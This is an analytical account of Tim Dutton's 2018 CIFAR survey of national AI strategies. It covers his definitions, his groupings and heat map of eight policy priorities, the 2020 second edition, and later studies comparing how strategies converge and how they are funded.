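# Tim Dutton on how governments approach AI: competitiveness, ethics and gaps

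## Tim Dutton's survey and the first national AI strategies

In 2018 Tim Dutton, a Canadian AI policy researcher, surveyed the first national AI strategies, in which governments set out how they planned to promote artificial intelligence and handle its effects. Canada released its strategy in March 2017. China and Finland followed before the end of the year, as Faveri and Bhasin (2026) recount in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. By November 2018 Dutton had listed 18 strategies, and ten more governments had said they would release theirs within a year.

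In 2018, Dutton published articles on how governments approach AI, including "An Overview of National AI Strategies", in Politics + AI, a publication on the blogging site Medium. In December of that year, the research organization CIFAR published *Building an AI World*, with Dutton as lead author and Brent Barron and Gaga Boskovic as contributing authors. This account is based on the CIFAR report and on descriptions of his articles in independent works.

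The CIFAR report opens with economics, citing an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could make possible an extra US$13 trillion of economic activity by 2030. Dutton describes governments as building on their own research and industrial strengths to pursue growth and competitiveness. He was also struck that governments around the world were releasing national plans for the same technology almost at once, which had never happened before. The plans were hard to follow because some were published on government websites, others were included in budget announcements, and some came from task forces outside government. Dutton wrote the overview for policymakers, businesses and civil society groups who needed to know who had announced what.

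### CIFAR and its stake in the subject

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity based in Toronto. It supports long-term collaboration among researchers from different countries and disciplines. The governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec fund it, along with foundations, companies and individual donors.

CIFAR also led one of the strategies that Dutton surveyed. In 2017 the Canadian government appointed it to develop and lead the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, as Kung (2020) notes in the second edition of *Building an AI World*. The strategy had C$125 million in funding, according to Mann (2018) in *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*. C$86.5 million of this was for recruiting and keeping talent, partly through research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. CIFAR announced the first 29 holders, out of a planned 50, at a meeting in Montreal on December 3, 2018, and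 published Dutton's report on 18 national strategies on December 6.

CIFAR also had ties to two other governments on the list. In August 2018 it announced a series of workshops on AI and society with France's National Centre for Scientific Research and the British funding body UK Research and Innovation (*International workshops to examine how the AI revolution will change society*, 2018). The three countries were to fund teams studying the ethical, social, legal and economic effects of AI, with up to nine workshops in 2019.

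It is hard to tell whether any of this influenced the survey. The most obvious place to look is Dutton's statement that Canada was the first country to release and implement an AI strategy, which holds up reasonably well. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a compilation of data from Stanford University, also lists Canada's 2017 strategy as the world's first national AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin write that it is "widely" regarded as the first, though both work at Canadian institutions, so their support is slightly weaker evidence. Engelke's *AI, society and governance* (2020), a primer from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, agrees that Canada was first but gives the year as 2016, which appears to be a mistake.

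Dutton also doesn't score countries, so the survey has no ranking that Canada could lead. Dutton's description of Canada's own strategy is not especially flattering, as it groups the strategy with those that deal almost exclusively with research and talent.

### What counts as a strategy

Dutton defines a national AI strategy as a set of coordinated government policies meant to maximize the benefits of AI and minimize its costs for the economy and society. Dutton calls "coordinated" the key word and explains it mainly by pointing to countries that the definition excludes.

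The United States is the main example of a country that, in Dutton's judgment, had AI initiatives but no overarching strategy to guide them. In 2018 the federal government was investing in AI research and working to remove regulatory barriers. Dutton leaves out Brazil's E-Digital Strategy because it covered digital policy in general, with AI as one part, and he leaves out the Czech Republic's RIS3 innovation strategy for the same reason. Nigeria had announced a new National Agency for Research in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, which Dutton treats as a single initiative that was not part of any strategy.

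The definition of a national AI strategy requires several policies, focused on AI and coordinated under one plan. Strictly speaking, only the United States fails to meet it for lack of coordination. Brazil fails because AI was not the focus of its plan, and Nigeria because a single agency is not a set of policies.

The definition requires little actual policy, though. The United States spent heavily on AI but was not on the list, while another government was listed for an unfunded document written by an outside task force. This is odd for a definition built on the word "policies". Dutton handles the problem by separating funded strategies from unfunded ones.

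The exclusion of the United States is debatable. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, points to the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan of 2016, which policy specialists usually treat as the first statement of American strategy on AI infrastructure. If that plan counts, Canada was not first. Canada's strategy was also nearly all research and talent, so the American plan can't be excluded for focusing on research. A better reason to exclude it is that Canada's strategy had a budget and a single organization in charge. But a reader could reasonably use different criteria, and the organization in charge of Canada's strategy also published Dutton's survey.

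Other surveys have drawn the line elsewhere. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* defines an AI strategy as a policy document that communicates the aim of supporting AI development while maximizing its benefits for society. This definition leaves out the word "coordinated" and the costs of AI, so a document alone is enough. But Kung kept the coordination test for CIFAR's second edition in 2020, which makes the two CIFAR counts easier to compare with each other than with an outside count.

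The AI Index has the shorter list despite its looser wording. It counts more than 30 countries and regions after Canada as of December 2020, whereas Faveri and Bhasin find that 49 countries had released strategies by the end of that year. "More than 30" could technically include 49, but a team that had counted 49 would probably have said so. The difference more likely reflects how thoroughly each team searched. Faveri and Bhasin checked 205 countries one at a time, several years later, while the AI Index drew on government websites, news coverage and a database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Dutton's count of 18 may also be incomplete, as Dutton admits, because the field was moving fast and the documents took many forms.

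### Four groups of countries

With the definition in place, Dutton sorts governments into four groups.

| Group | What put a government in it | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Funded strategies | Specific policies and money at the first announcement | Nine, including Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom |
| Guiding documents | Objectives for later policy, with no funding at the first announcement | Nine, including China, Finland, Germany, India, Japan, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates |
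| Strategies in development | A statement that a strategy was on its way | Germany and the European Union, among others |
| AI policies without a coordinated strategy | Related policies, but no overall plan | The United States and Russia |

France's AI strategy is an example of what Dutton means by a funded strategy. When President Emmanuel Macron announced it in March 2018, it already had €1.5 billion in funding for a national network of research institutes, an open data policy, and support for AI start-ups and "national champions", the large domestic companies that a government chooses to back.

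Dutton classifies each strategy by what it contained on the day it was announced and disregards what came afterwards. He therefore counts China's Next Generation AI Plan as a guiding document, even though the government had already acted on parts of it by the time he wrote. The plan outlined measures the government might take later, such as building industrial parks for AI companies and teaching AI in primary and secondary schools. The government had since announced a US$2 billion park with room for up to 400 companies and released an AI textbook for high school students.

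The rule makes sense because governments kept adding initiatives, and a survey that included them all would have compared one country's opening statement with another's two years of follow-up. But it makes the label "guiding document" easy to misread. The label describes how a strategy started and gives very little indication of how much the government did afterward. Five of the nine governments with guiding documents (Japan, China, the United Arab Emirates, Finland and Sweden) had already begun to carry them out by November 2018.

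The groups also overlap. Before the British government released its strategy, the AI Sector Deal, it commissioned an independent review of the AI industry from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jerome Pesenti, a former vice president of IBM Watson. They delivered 18 recommendations in October 2017, many of which appeared in the Sector Deal six months later. France also had an advisory document, Cédric Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, but it came out alongside the official strategy that drew on it. Dutton places both countries in the funded group. Germany belongs to two groups because it had a guiding document and, like the European Union, had promised a fully funded plan by the end of 2018.

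Dutton's summary doesn't clearly distinguish strategies that had funding at the start from those that didn't. His introduction describes the strategies of all 17 governments that followed Canada as worth millions or even billions of dollars, but by his later count only eight of the 17 had funding at the start. Perhaps the introduction includes funding that arrived afterwards. The later count, which including Canada gives nine strategies with initial funding and nine without, is more careful and safer to cite.

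The United States and Russia are the only members of the last group, which is slightly puzzling because Nigeria, which had an AI policy but no coordinated strategy, would seem to qualify too. Dutton gives no rule for separating the cases, but he notes that many people see the United States and Russia as key actors in a "global AI race" and that both fund substantial AI research through their militaries. Presumably he included them because they were too important to leave off the map. The survey's findings about what governments prioritize come from the 18 strategies, so they leave out two countries that any account of AI and state power would have to include.

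### What the survey does not try to do

The list stops at November 2018 and was soon out of date. Russia, which had been in the group without a national strategy, published one in October 2019, and Brazil opened consultations on an AI strategy that December, as Kung records. By January 2020 the CIFAR count had risen from 18 to 28. Faveri and Bhasin put the number of countries with a published strategy at 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in progress and five more that governments had called for. Their categories are close to Dutton's but don't separate strategies by funding. They also find that most major economies had revised their first strategies by 2025 or were doing so, so many of the documents Dutton read are no longer current policy.

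Dutton set the report's other limit deliberately, writing twice that it does not aim to compare or evaluate the strategies. Dutton does compare the 18 strategies in a loose sense, sorting their measures into eight areas of public policy and noting which strategies resemble each other, but does not rank the governments or judge whose plan is better. The stated reason is that it was too early to determine best practices. That caution seems fair, since Engelke was still writing in March 2020 that AI policymaking had no accepted set of best practices.

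Dutton's survey records what governments emphasized in their AI plans, so writers can cite it to show that a given strategy put industry ahead of ethics. Dutton does not judge whether a government was wrong to do so. Anyone who quotes the CIFAR report as a criticism of governments for pursuing competitiveness or neglecting ethics is adding that criticism themselves.

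## How the report ranked government priorities

To find out what governments cared about most, Dutton sorted the measures in each of the 18 strategies, as first announced, into eight areas of public policy. He then judged how much emphasis each strategy gave each area. The result is a heat map with a row for each strategy and a column for each policy area, in which darker green means more emphasis.

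Dutton rates how much a strategy emphasizes an area by the funding and attention the area received within that strategy. He gives no formula for combining the two and doesn't explain how he measured attention, so another researcher could easily produce a somewhat different map from the same 18 documents.

### The eight policy areas

*L'ère de l'IA* (Dutton, Barron and Boskovic, 2018), the French edition of the report, profiles each government's measures in an annex. The examples below come from those profiles. The last column counts how many of the 18 strategies had at least one measure in the area. Dutton did not publish these counts, but they are easy to work out from the profiles.

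| Policy area | What counts | Example | Strategies with a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | New centers or programs for basic or applied AI research, or more money for public research | South Korea: five new centers to study AI in fields such as robotics and cars | 16 |
| AI talent development | Funding to attract, keep and train AI specialists, including research chairs and AI degrees | Taiwan: a program for 1,000 AI researchers and 10,000 AI professionals | 18 |
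| Skills and the future of work | Help for students and workers in general, through science education, digital skills or lifelong learning | Finland: open online courses and vouchers for learning new skills | 9 |
| Industrialization | Programs to get companies to adopt AI, including investment in strategic sectors, money for start-ups and smaller firms, and plans for company clusters | Japan: a roadmap for AI in health, welfare and transport | 17 |
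| Ethical AI standards | A council, committee or task force to write standards or regulations, or funding for research and pilots on explainable and transparent AI | India: an ethics council at each research center | 15 |
| Data and digital infrastructure | Funding for open data, plus test environments and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under special rules | France: a health data hub | 13 |
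| AI in government | Pilot programs that use AI to improve public services and administration | Finland: a public chatbot called Aurora | 11 |
| Inclusion and social well-being | Efforts to make AI serve inclusive growth and to bring people of diverse backgrounds into the field | France: public investment in companies that show their AI does not discriminate | 6 |

The French annex has no profile of Sweden, so the tally takes Sweden's measures from Kung's 2020 profile of the same strategy. The annex also seems to contain copying mistakes. Japan's entries on ethics and government match Italy's almost word for word, and Singapore's entry on the future of work matches Mexico's. Those three entries are blank in Kung's edition, so the tally excludes them.

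### What came first and what came last

Industrialization was the top priority in eight of the 18 strategies, and scientific research was the top priority in seven. These rankings are Dutton's own reading of the documents, although he writes of countries "ranking" industrialization as their most important area.

The order reverses when Dutton looks at the top three priorities. Research was among them in 16 strategies and industrialization in 13. Only Italy and the United Arab Emirates had no research measures, so if the heat map agrees with the profiles, every government that had a research policy put it in its top three. Seventeen governments had some policy for industrialization, but four of them ranked it below the top three.

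Inclusion received the least priority and the future of work the second least. The number of strategies addressing each area is consistent with this ranking. Six strategies contained any measure on inclusion, and nine contained one on the future of work.

Five strategies covered all eight areas: according to the profiles, those of China, the European Union, Germany, India and the United Kingdom. Dutton also counts seven strategies that covered four areas or fewer, but the profiles show six if the copied entries are included and eight if they are removed. A discrepancy of one is small, but industrialization also led research by only one strategy, so it is safer to say that the two shared first place.

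Ethics is harder to rank because the heat map has shades but no numbers, and Dutton's text gives no count for ethics or talent. Research or industrialization led in 15 strategies, so ethics can have led in at most the remaining three, which Dutton doesn't name. Two of them were probably those of Italy and the United Arab Emirates, whose stated goals were to bring AI into public administration. The third may have been India's, because its profile describes inclusion as the overarching goal. If these guesses are right, ethics didn't come first in any strategy.

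Ethics may still have ranked second or third in a fair number of strategies. The 18 strategies had 54 top-three places in total. Research and industrialization took 29, leaving 25 for the other six areas, or about four each on average. Talent probably took a good part of those 25, since every strategy had some measure for it, but the text has no breakdown.

Economic and research goals ranked highest, and ethics ranked in the middle, with at least two areas below it. Fifteen of the 18 governments had some ethics measure, making it the fourth most common area. The report therefore does not support the claim that governments ignored ethics or put it last. Governments most often left out the areas concerned with who benefits from AI and what happens to workers.

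The strategies' stated goals are better evidence of a focus on competitiveness than the heat map is. Dutton and colleagues record an overall goal for each government they profile. China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, South Korea wanted to catch up with the United States and China, and Finland wanted to become the world leader in applying AI. Only two of the goals mention ethics or regulation. The European Union wanted to ensure an ethical framework and France wanted to create regulations for AI, but both goals also included economic aims.

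Dutton's choice of categories also made ethics fairly easy to see. The OECD sorts the priorities in national AI plans into five themes, some of which match a framework for economic competitiveness by the business scholar Michael Porter:

- research capability and skills
- demand
- supporting industries
- company strategy and competition
- the way governments organize and coordinate their own work

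The OECD treats transparency, human rights and ethics as a growing concern outside these five themes, while Dutton gives ethics its own column alongside industry and research.

### Why the shades can't be compared between countries

A dark green square means that Dutton judged an area to matter a lot compared with the other areas in the same strategy. The shades don't show how spending compares between governments, and Dutton warns that light green in one country could represent a larger investment than dark green in another.

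A government that spent a tenth of a US$2 billion strategy on ethics would have a pale ethics square, while one that devoted all of a US$25 million strategy to it would have the darkest possible square. But the first would spend US$200 million on ethics, eight times the second government's entire budget. These totals are realistic, since South Korea's strategy was worth nearly US$2 billion and Australia's less than US$25 million.

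The report's headline numbers give every strategy equal weight, whatever its size. Dutton counts eight strategies that put industrialization first, but this doesn't show that governments as a group spent more on industry than on research, or how much any of them spent on ethics.

### Money and attention in one measure

The biggest problem with the method is that emphasis combines attention and funding, although a government can discuss ethics or industry at very little cost. Nine of the 18 strategies had no funding when their governments announced them, so Dutton could rank their priorities only by the attention each received. Research or industrialization ranked first in 15 strategies. At most nine of those 15 can have had funding, so at least six of the top rankings are based only on what a document discussed.

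Attention is also hard to measure. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Government of Canada published in 2026, lists protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy as the first of its six pillars, but that chapter is the shortest, at three pages. The chapters on empowering Canadians and on building a "sovereign AI foundation" have eight pages each. Protection would therefore rank first by order and last by length. Dutton would have faced choices like this in 2018, and he doesn't explain how he made them.

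Dutton said he looked at strategic priorities, rather than the policies themselves or funding levels, because AI was a young and fast-moving field. That is a sensible reason not to rank countries by budget, but it is hard to reconcile with a measure that depends partly on funding. Presumably he meant that he considered how each government divided its money, not how much it had in total.

Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, tried to rely less on judgment in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*. They check whether a strategy contains particular components, then place each country in the group it most resembles. For the management of algorithms, for example, the "high" group has all four components, the "medium" group covers only bias and transparency, and the "low" group has none. Outsiders can check this method more easily than Dutton's. But it gives low ratings to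 governments that deliberately did only a few things, while Dutton's measure at least shows what they were trying to do. Canada, for instance, comes out low on all six attributes that Brookings examines.

### Only the first announcement counts

Dutton judged strategies by their first announcements for the sake of "a more systematic review", but this means the results can go out of date very quickly, as they did for Denmark. For the 2018 heat map, Dutton used a Danish strategy from January 2018 that had no measures on inclusion or on AI in government, and whose only ethics measure was a council to make recommendations on data ethics. Fourteen months later, in March 2019, Denmark published a new strategy with measures in all eight areas. Kung records that it set out six ethical principles and aimed to make Denmark a frontrunner in the responsible development and use of AI.

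The earlier Danish document was also a plan for digital growth in general. Dutton excluded Brazil's digital strategy for being too broad, so it's odd that he included Denmark's. The Danish focus on business is also less surprising given that a plan for digital growth will naturally be about business.

The 18 documents also ranged in form from websites to task force reports, which affects what they emphasize. Australia's strategy was an item in the federal budget, and a budget item has much less room for ethics or inclusion than a long task force report. Kung later reclassified Australia and Italy as still developing their strategies, so two of the 18 rows in the heat map come from documents that CIFAR stopped counting as strategies.

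### What "ethics" leaves out

Dutton counts a government as addressing ethics if it creates a body to write standards or regulations, or funds research on explainable AI. Most of the entries fit this definition. Mexico's strategy proposed an ethics council, Finland planned public consultations for a later report, and Canada's entry is "thought leadership" through a program run by CIFAR, which published the survey. None of these measures would have restricted what companies or government agencies could do.

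A few governments went further. France promised that all public algorithms would be transparent and explainable, and China planned a system of explainability and accountability. The United Arab Emirates was considering a law on the safe use of AI. The tally counts all of these the same as a council or a consultation, and Dutton doesn't say how much the shading distinguishes them.

Dutton and colleagues list some of the firmest rules under data and digital infrastructure rather than ethics, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a binding privacy law. They put Finland's planned legislation on data rights there too. The ethics column can therefore make a government look more active than it was if it had only a committee, or less active if its binding rules were about data.

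The ethics and research categories also overlap. Singapore invited research proposals on explainability, AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Dutton and colleagues list the invitation under research, although their definition of ethics includes funding for explainable AI. If they had listed it under ethics, Singapore would look more interested in ethics and a little less interested in research.

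Kung moved some measures to different categories in the second edition. The 2018 annex lists China's plans to use AI in health care, education and pensions under inclusion. Kung lists them under government, which leaves "maintain social stability" as China's only inclusion measure. China's policy hadn't changed between the two editions, but China appears to be doing much less on inclusion in the second.

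Dutton gives no specific reason for defining ethics as he does. The closest he comes is his general caution about judging strategies so early. That caution has some merit, because the oldest strategy on his list was only 20 months old in November 2018, so there was very little enforcement to study. In 2020, Kung still listed as open questions how far governments had followed through on their strategies and what accountability mechanisms they had set up to track implementation.

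## Whether governments' strategies are alike

The main finding of the 2018 survey is that governments took very different approaches to promoting AI. Dutton considered nearly all of the 18 strategies unique and found that only Australia and Singapore had similar areas of focus and investment. He was comparing whole rows of the heat map, which show the areas each strategy emphasized and how strongly. Governments can differ on that overall pattern and still agree on the main points, and Dutton notes that research or industrialization came first in 15 of the 18 strategies.

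Dutton doesn't say how close two rows had to be to count as similar, and his wording varies a little. In the conclusion he writes that no two of the 18 strategies had the same set of priorities, which presumably means Australia's and Singapore's were close but not identical.

### Four types of strategy

Dutton calls the strategies unique but sorts them into four types. Three are funded: research and talent, industrialization, and comprehensive. The fourth, guiding documents, had no funding at first.

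Dutton uses Canada and South Korea as examples of research and talent strategies. Canada set up three AI research institutes and paid to attract and keep researchers. South Korea planned new research centers and six graduate programs to train 5,000 AI specialists. Both governments also had some plans for industry. Canada's institutes would work with companies, and South Korea would fund industrial projects, but Dutton judged that these plans were not the top priority.

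Dutton puts Taiwan in the industrialization group with Australia, Denmark and Singapore. These governments also funded research and training, but they mainly wanted to build a cluster of AI companies or help existing businesses use AI. The line between this group and the research group is a matter of judgment, because Taiwan's program for AI researchers and professionals would also fit in a research and talent strategy.

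The United Kingdom, for example, has a comprehensive strategy, meaning one that funds nearly all eight policy areas. The government increased research funding, supported fellowships named after Alan Turing and put new money into science and mathematics education. It also secured more than £300 million in private investment and created a Centre for Data Ethics and an AI Council to advise ministers.

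The guiding documents have no shared emphasis. Those of China, Germany and India were as broad as the comprehensive strategies, and Dutton expected Germany to join France and the United Kingdom in the comprehensive group once it released a funded plan. So for half of the 18 strategies, knowing the type tells a reader very little about what the government wanted.

### How much "unique" tells us

Random rankings would almost always be unique too, according to an illustrative calculation that is not in the CIFAR report. Suppose each government had put the eight policy areas in a random order. There are 40,320 possible orders (8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1), so any two strategies would have a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching. Since 18 strategies make 153 pairs, at least one match would occur about 0.4% of the time.

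If governments had chosen their priorities at random, they would almost always have ended up with 18 different strategies. The lack of an exact match is therefore weak evidence that they thought differently about AI.

Agreement on the top priority is much less likely to arise by chance. If priorities were chosen at random, research or industrialization would come first in about a quarter of the 18 strategies, or 4.5, but Dutton counted 15. The chance of getting 15 or more at random is about one in three million. That slightly overstates the case, because the two areas were picked after seeing the results. Allowing for all 28 possible pairs of the eight areas still leaves a chance of roughly one in 100,000.

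In Dutton's figures, research was among the top three priorities in 16 strategies and industrialization in 13, so at least 11 strategies must have had both. Only six other areas could fill the remaining place in those 11, so at least five pairs of strategies must have had the same top three priorities, ignoring order. This is hard to reconcile with a general impression that every government took a different approach, although it doesn't contradict what Dutton wrote about whole strategies.

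The model is rough. The heat map uses shades, so two areas in one strategy can tie, and a tie for third place would distort the count of shared priorities. The map also has blank cells, since most strategies skipped at least one area. If all 18 strategies had covered only four areas, each government would have had 1,680 ways to choose and rank them, and random choice would still have produced a match only about 9% of the time. Governments also read each other's plans, so their choices weren't independent, which makes the agreement on top priorities less of a coincidence and more in need of explanation.

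### The second edition and its three clusters

The second edition of the CIFAR report, led by Johnny Kung and published in May 2020, covers 28 strategies. It keeps the eight policy areas but no longer tries to give each area its own rank. Instead, each area in each strategy gets a specificity value from 0 to 5 for how concrete the government's measures are.

| Specificity value | What the strategy contains in that area |
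|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the area |
| 1 | A statement that the area matters, with no concrete goals or measures |
| 2 or 3 | Broad goals, or a plan to develop measures later |
| 4 or 5 | Specific measures, perhaps with funding |

Scoring each area separately avoids a problem with ranking them, where one always has to come last. A government with detailed plans for all eight areas can score 5 in each, and two such governments will have the same scores.

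Kung used hierarchical clustering to find out which strategies were alike. The method treats each strategy as a point with eight coordinates, one for each policy area, and measures the straight-line distance between points. It joins the closest strategies first and then keeps joining groups until they form a single tree. With this measure, one large gap counts for more than several small ones. For example, two imaginary strategies that differ by one point in all eight areas are about 2.8 units apart. Two that differ only on inclusion are 5 units apart if one has detailed measures on it and the other never mentions it. The method is therefore good at separating narrow strategies from broad ones.

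Kung finds three main clusters:

- strategies focused on AI research and development, which here includes talent and industrial policy
- strategies that cover most areas but with less specific measures
- strategies that cover most areas with specific measures

Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Japan all fall into the research and development cluster. In 2018 Dutton divided these five among three types, with Canada and South Korea under research and talent, Singapore and Taiwan under industrialization, and Japan among the guiding documents. The clusters mainly separate narrow strategies from broad ones, so his distinction between research and industrial strategies disappears. But clustering produces groups from almost any data, so I wouldn't treat either set of groups as the natural one.

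The newer strategies tended to be more comprehensive than those from before the first edition. In the first edition, for example, only inclusion received less priority than the future of work, but all the new strategies recognized that AI would affect it, and most had measures to deal with it. The comparison between old and new strategies is fairly sound because Kung scored both on the same scale.

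The European Union may be responsible for part of the change. In December 2018 it released a comprehensive plan and encouraged its members to have similar national strategies in place by mid-2019, which Kung suggests as a possible cause. Consistent with this, ten of the 16 new strategies came from EU member countries, and an eleventh was the EU's own plan. The plan can't be the whole explanation, since Germany published its strategy a month before the EU did.

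Across all 28 strategies, data and digital infrastructure, talent, and industrial policy had the most specific measures, while AI in government and inclusion had the fewest. Kung notes that many governments called equity and inclusion important principles, but few had very specific measures for them. Research was not among the most detailed areas, although nearly every government had put it in its top three in 2018.

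### What 74 later strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin ask whether national strategies are converging, meaning alike or becoming more alike. They read 74 national strategies from 2017 to 2025 to list recurring elements, then reread them and coded each element as present (1) or absent (0), keeping the passage that supported each decision. They sorted the elements into goals (what a policy should achieve), approaches (how to achieve it) and principles (the values to uphold in doing so).

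| Element | Kind | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Nearly every government promised to support research and use AI ethically, and about four in five wanted to become a leader in AI. Governments agreed much less on human rights and national security as goals. Fewer than 35 strategies included respect for human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments use similar general language but differ on the specific commitments that would put it into practice.

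The low numbers for human rights and national security may understate governments' attention to them. Human rights also appear in the coding scheme as a principle, so a strategy without a human rights goal may still include a commitment to uphold rights. Faveri and Bhasin point out that national security may be rare because governments deal with it in separate defense strategies. They also warn of "ethics washing", or ethical language with little behind it, but the coding doesn't detect this because a strategy can score 1 for ethical use whether it contains a slogan or a law.

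The study gives better evidence that strategies are alike than that they are becoming more alike. Research support is missing from only three of the 74 strategies, so it must have been common from the start and could hardly have become more common. Faveri and Bhasin report that convergence sped up after 2020, but they track it by counting how often each element appears each year, and they acknowledge that those counts rise and fall with the number of strategies published. Percentages wouldn't have helped much, because the sample has only three strategies from 2017 and five from 2018.

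Those numbers are also too small to really test Dutton's claim about the first 18 strategies. The sample leaves out documents that weren't available in English, including Taiwan's. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 for language, but their country list marks 20 strategies as written in other languages. They also count updated strategies separately, so some governments appear more than once. This could make the strategies look more alike, since a government's second plan will often resemble its first.

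Faveri and Bhasin's comparison of national and regional strategies gives some support to the idea that governments borrow from shared models. National strategies in Africa closely match the African Union's, perhaps because governments with little AI policy expertise used it as a template. EU members' strategies match the EU's on economic goals and regulation but give less attention to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries share broad ethical values with their regional strategy but differ from it on much else. The comparison doesn't show who copied whom, and Faveri and Bhasin leave the causes to later research.

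### Common goals, pursued with different effort

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, try to measure both which goals governments include in their AI strategies and how seriously they pursue them. Economic competitiveness was a goal in 95% of the strategies they studied, scientific leadership in 90% and ethical or responsible AI in 85%. They then rated how fully each strategy developed its goals, based on prominence in the text, the detail of the plans and the resources behind them. Economic and scientific goals generally scored highest. Ethical goals, though common, scored lower in many strategies.

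They also looked at whether governments connected their goals to policies. They found that 85% of strategies explicitly linked economic competitiveness to research funding, and 68% did the same for ethical governance and regulation. Ethics did lag behind, but most governments with an ethical goal seem to have tied it to some kind of rule. The gap is smaller than the phrase "ethics washing", which Azin and Zandhessami also use, would suggest.

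There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample size as "15-20" strategies, but their table lists 20, and 68% of 20 is 13.6, which isn't a whole number. They also favored strategies that covered goals, forecasting and implementation thoroughly, which left out many narrow ones and probably made governments look more alike than they were. But their account of change over time agrees with Kung's. Strategies from 2017 and 2018 concentrated on the economy and science, those from 2019 and 2020 paid more attention to ethics and workers, and later ones were more balanced.

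### Why these findings can all hold

The studies seem to disagree mainly because they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutton | The priority of each area within a strategy | Nearly all strategies differ, though most put research or industrialization first |
| Kung | How specific the measures are in each area | Three clusters, with newer strategies more comprehensive |
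| Faveri and Bhasin | Whether an element is present | Near-universal support for research and ethical use, much less for human rights goals |
| Azin and Zandhessami | Whether a goal is present and how fully a strategy develops it | Ethical goals are common but often less developed than economic ones |

In 2018, for example, Canada and the United Kingdom both had measures on research, talent and ethics, so a study that only recorded whether such measures existed would treat the two countries as the same on all three. But Canada's ethics measure was a program of "thought leadership", while the United Kingdom created a new public center, so scoring the measures for specificity could distinguish them. Ranking how much each government cared about ethics relative to the rest of its plan could also distinguish them.

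The same strategies can look alike or different depending on the method used to compare them. Five of the 18 strategies in the CIFAR report touched all eight policy areas. If Dutton had recorded only which areas each strategy covered, those five would have been identical, but he looked at emphasis and so could call each of them unique.

A more recent study, Radu's *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026), compares strategies from 25 countries on eight dimensions, including regulation, public investment and workers' skills. It also finds that governments face many of the same issues but have chosen different solutions. Governments give sustained attention to research capacity and computing infrastructure, but most give little to AI's environmental effects. Subsidies and tax credits for companies vary widely. Radu finds that support for innovation still dominates.

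Canada's strategy, Dutton's clearest example of a narrow one, has since become much broader. The Government of Canada's 2026 strategy includes plans for privacy and online safety laws, free AI training, public services and support for Canadian companies, as well as research talent. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Across Dutton's eight areas, it would resemble Britain's 2018 strategy far more than Canada's earlier one. It also emphasizes international alliances and Canadian-controlled computing infrastructure, neither of which has its own category in the 2018 survey.

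## Funding, and what the strategies left out

Governments' AI budgets differed greatly in 2018. By Dutton's figures, South Korea's strategy was worth nearly US$2 billion, at least 75 times as much as Australia's, which was worth less than US$25 million.

The table covers seven of the nine funded strategies. All the sums except Australia's come from Kung, who profiled the same strategies in 2020 and converted the amounts to US dollars at January 2020 rates.

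| Government | Funding | In US dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | ₩2.2 trillion | 1.89 billion | Not given |
| France | €1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | Five years |
| United Kingdom | £950 million | 1.24 billion | Not given |
| Taiwan | NT$36 billion | 1.2 billion | Four years |
| Singapore | S$150 million | 111 million | Five years |
| Canada | C$125 million | 96 million | Not given |
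| Australia | Not given | Under 25 million | Not given |

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The totals cover different periods. France's is about 40% larger than Taiwan's, but France planned to spend its money over five years and Taiwan over four. Per year, that is about US$340 million for France and US$300 million for Taiwan, a difference of only 13%. South Korea's annual figure can't be calculated without knowing how many years its total covers.

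Some totals also include private money. The British figure of £950 million combines contributions from government, academia and industry, and Kung doesn't break it down by source. Dutton credits the same strategy with more than £300 million in private investment, but it isn't clear whether the £950 million includes that amount.

Governments can also count money they had already committed. Kung lists €266 million for Finland's final strategy, from June 2019, but more than four-fifths of that belongs to a business program and research grants that began in 2018. Including this money was not necessarily misleading, since it may have been a response to the Finnish task force's earlier reports. More than half of the Netherlands' €380 million was for individual training budgets, which Kung doesn't describe as limited to AI.

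China's funding came after its plan, when the government announced a US$2 billion AI park that cost slightly more than South Korea's whole strategy. Kung's 2020 profile still lists China's funding as "N/A", so ranking governments by these figures would absurdly put China below Australia.

### Funding in the 2020 edition

Kung counted 16 strategies published between November 2018 and January 2020, and eight of them specified funding for all or part of their measures. This was a looser standard than Dutton's, whose nine funded strategies out of 18 were those he called fully funded. Kung's eight include Malta, which specified €6 million for a few individual measures. Kung adds that most of the new strategies either had no money beyond existing government spending or had new money for only a few policies.

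Even the large sums included money that was only planned. Germany had allocated €500 million in its 2019 budget and hoped to reach €3 billion by 2025. The European Union listed about €4.9 billion on top of its yearly research funding, but €3.1 billion of this was for the years after 2020.

A missing funding figure doesn't mean that a government spent nothing. Russia planned to draw on its federal budget, state-owned companies and private investors, but its strategy included no total. The United States also had no figure, although its government was already paying for a great deal of AI research.

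### Areas that governments neglected

The heat map points to some gaps. Inclusion and the future of work ranked last, and seven strategies addressed four policy areas or fewer, while five addressed all eight.

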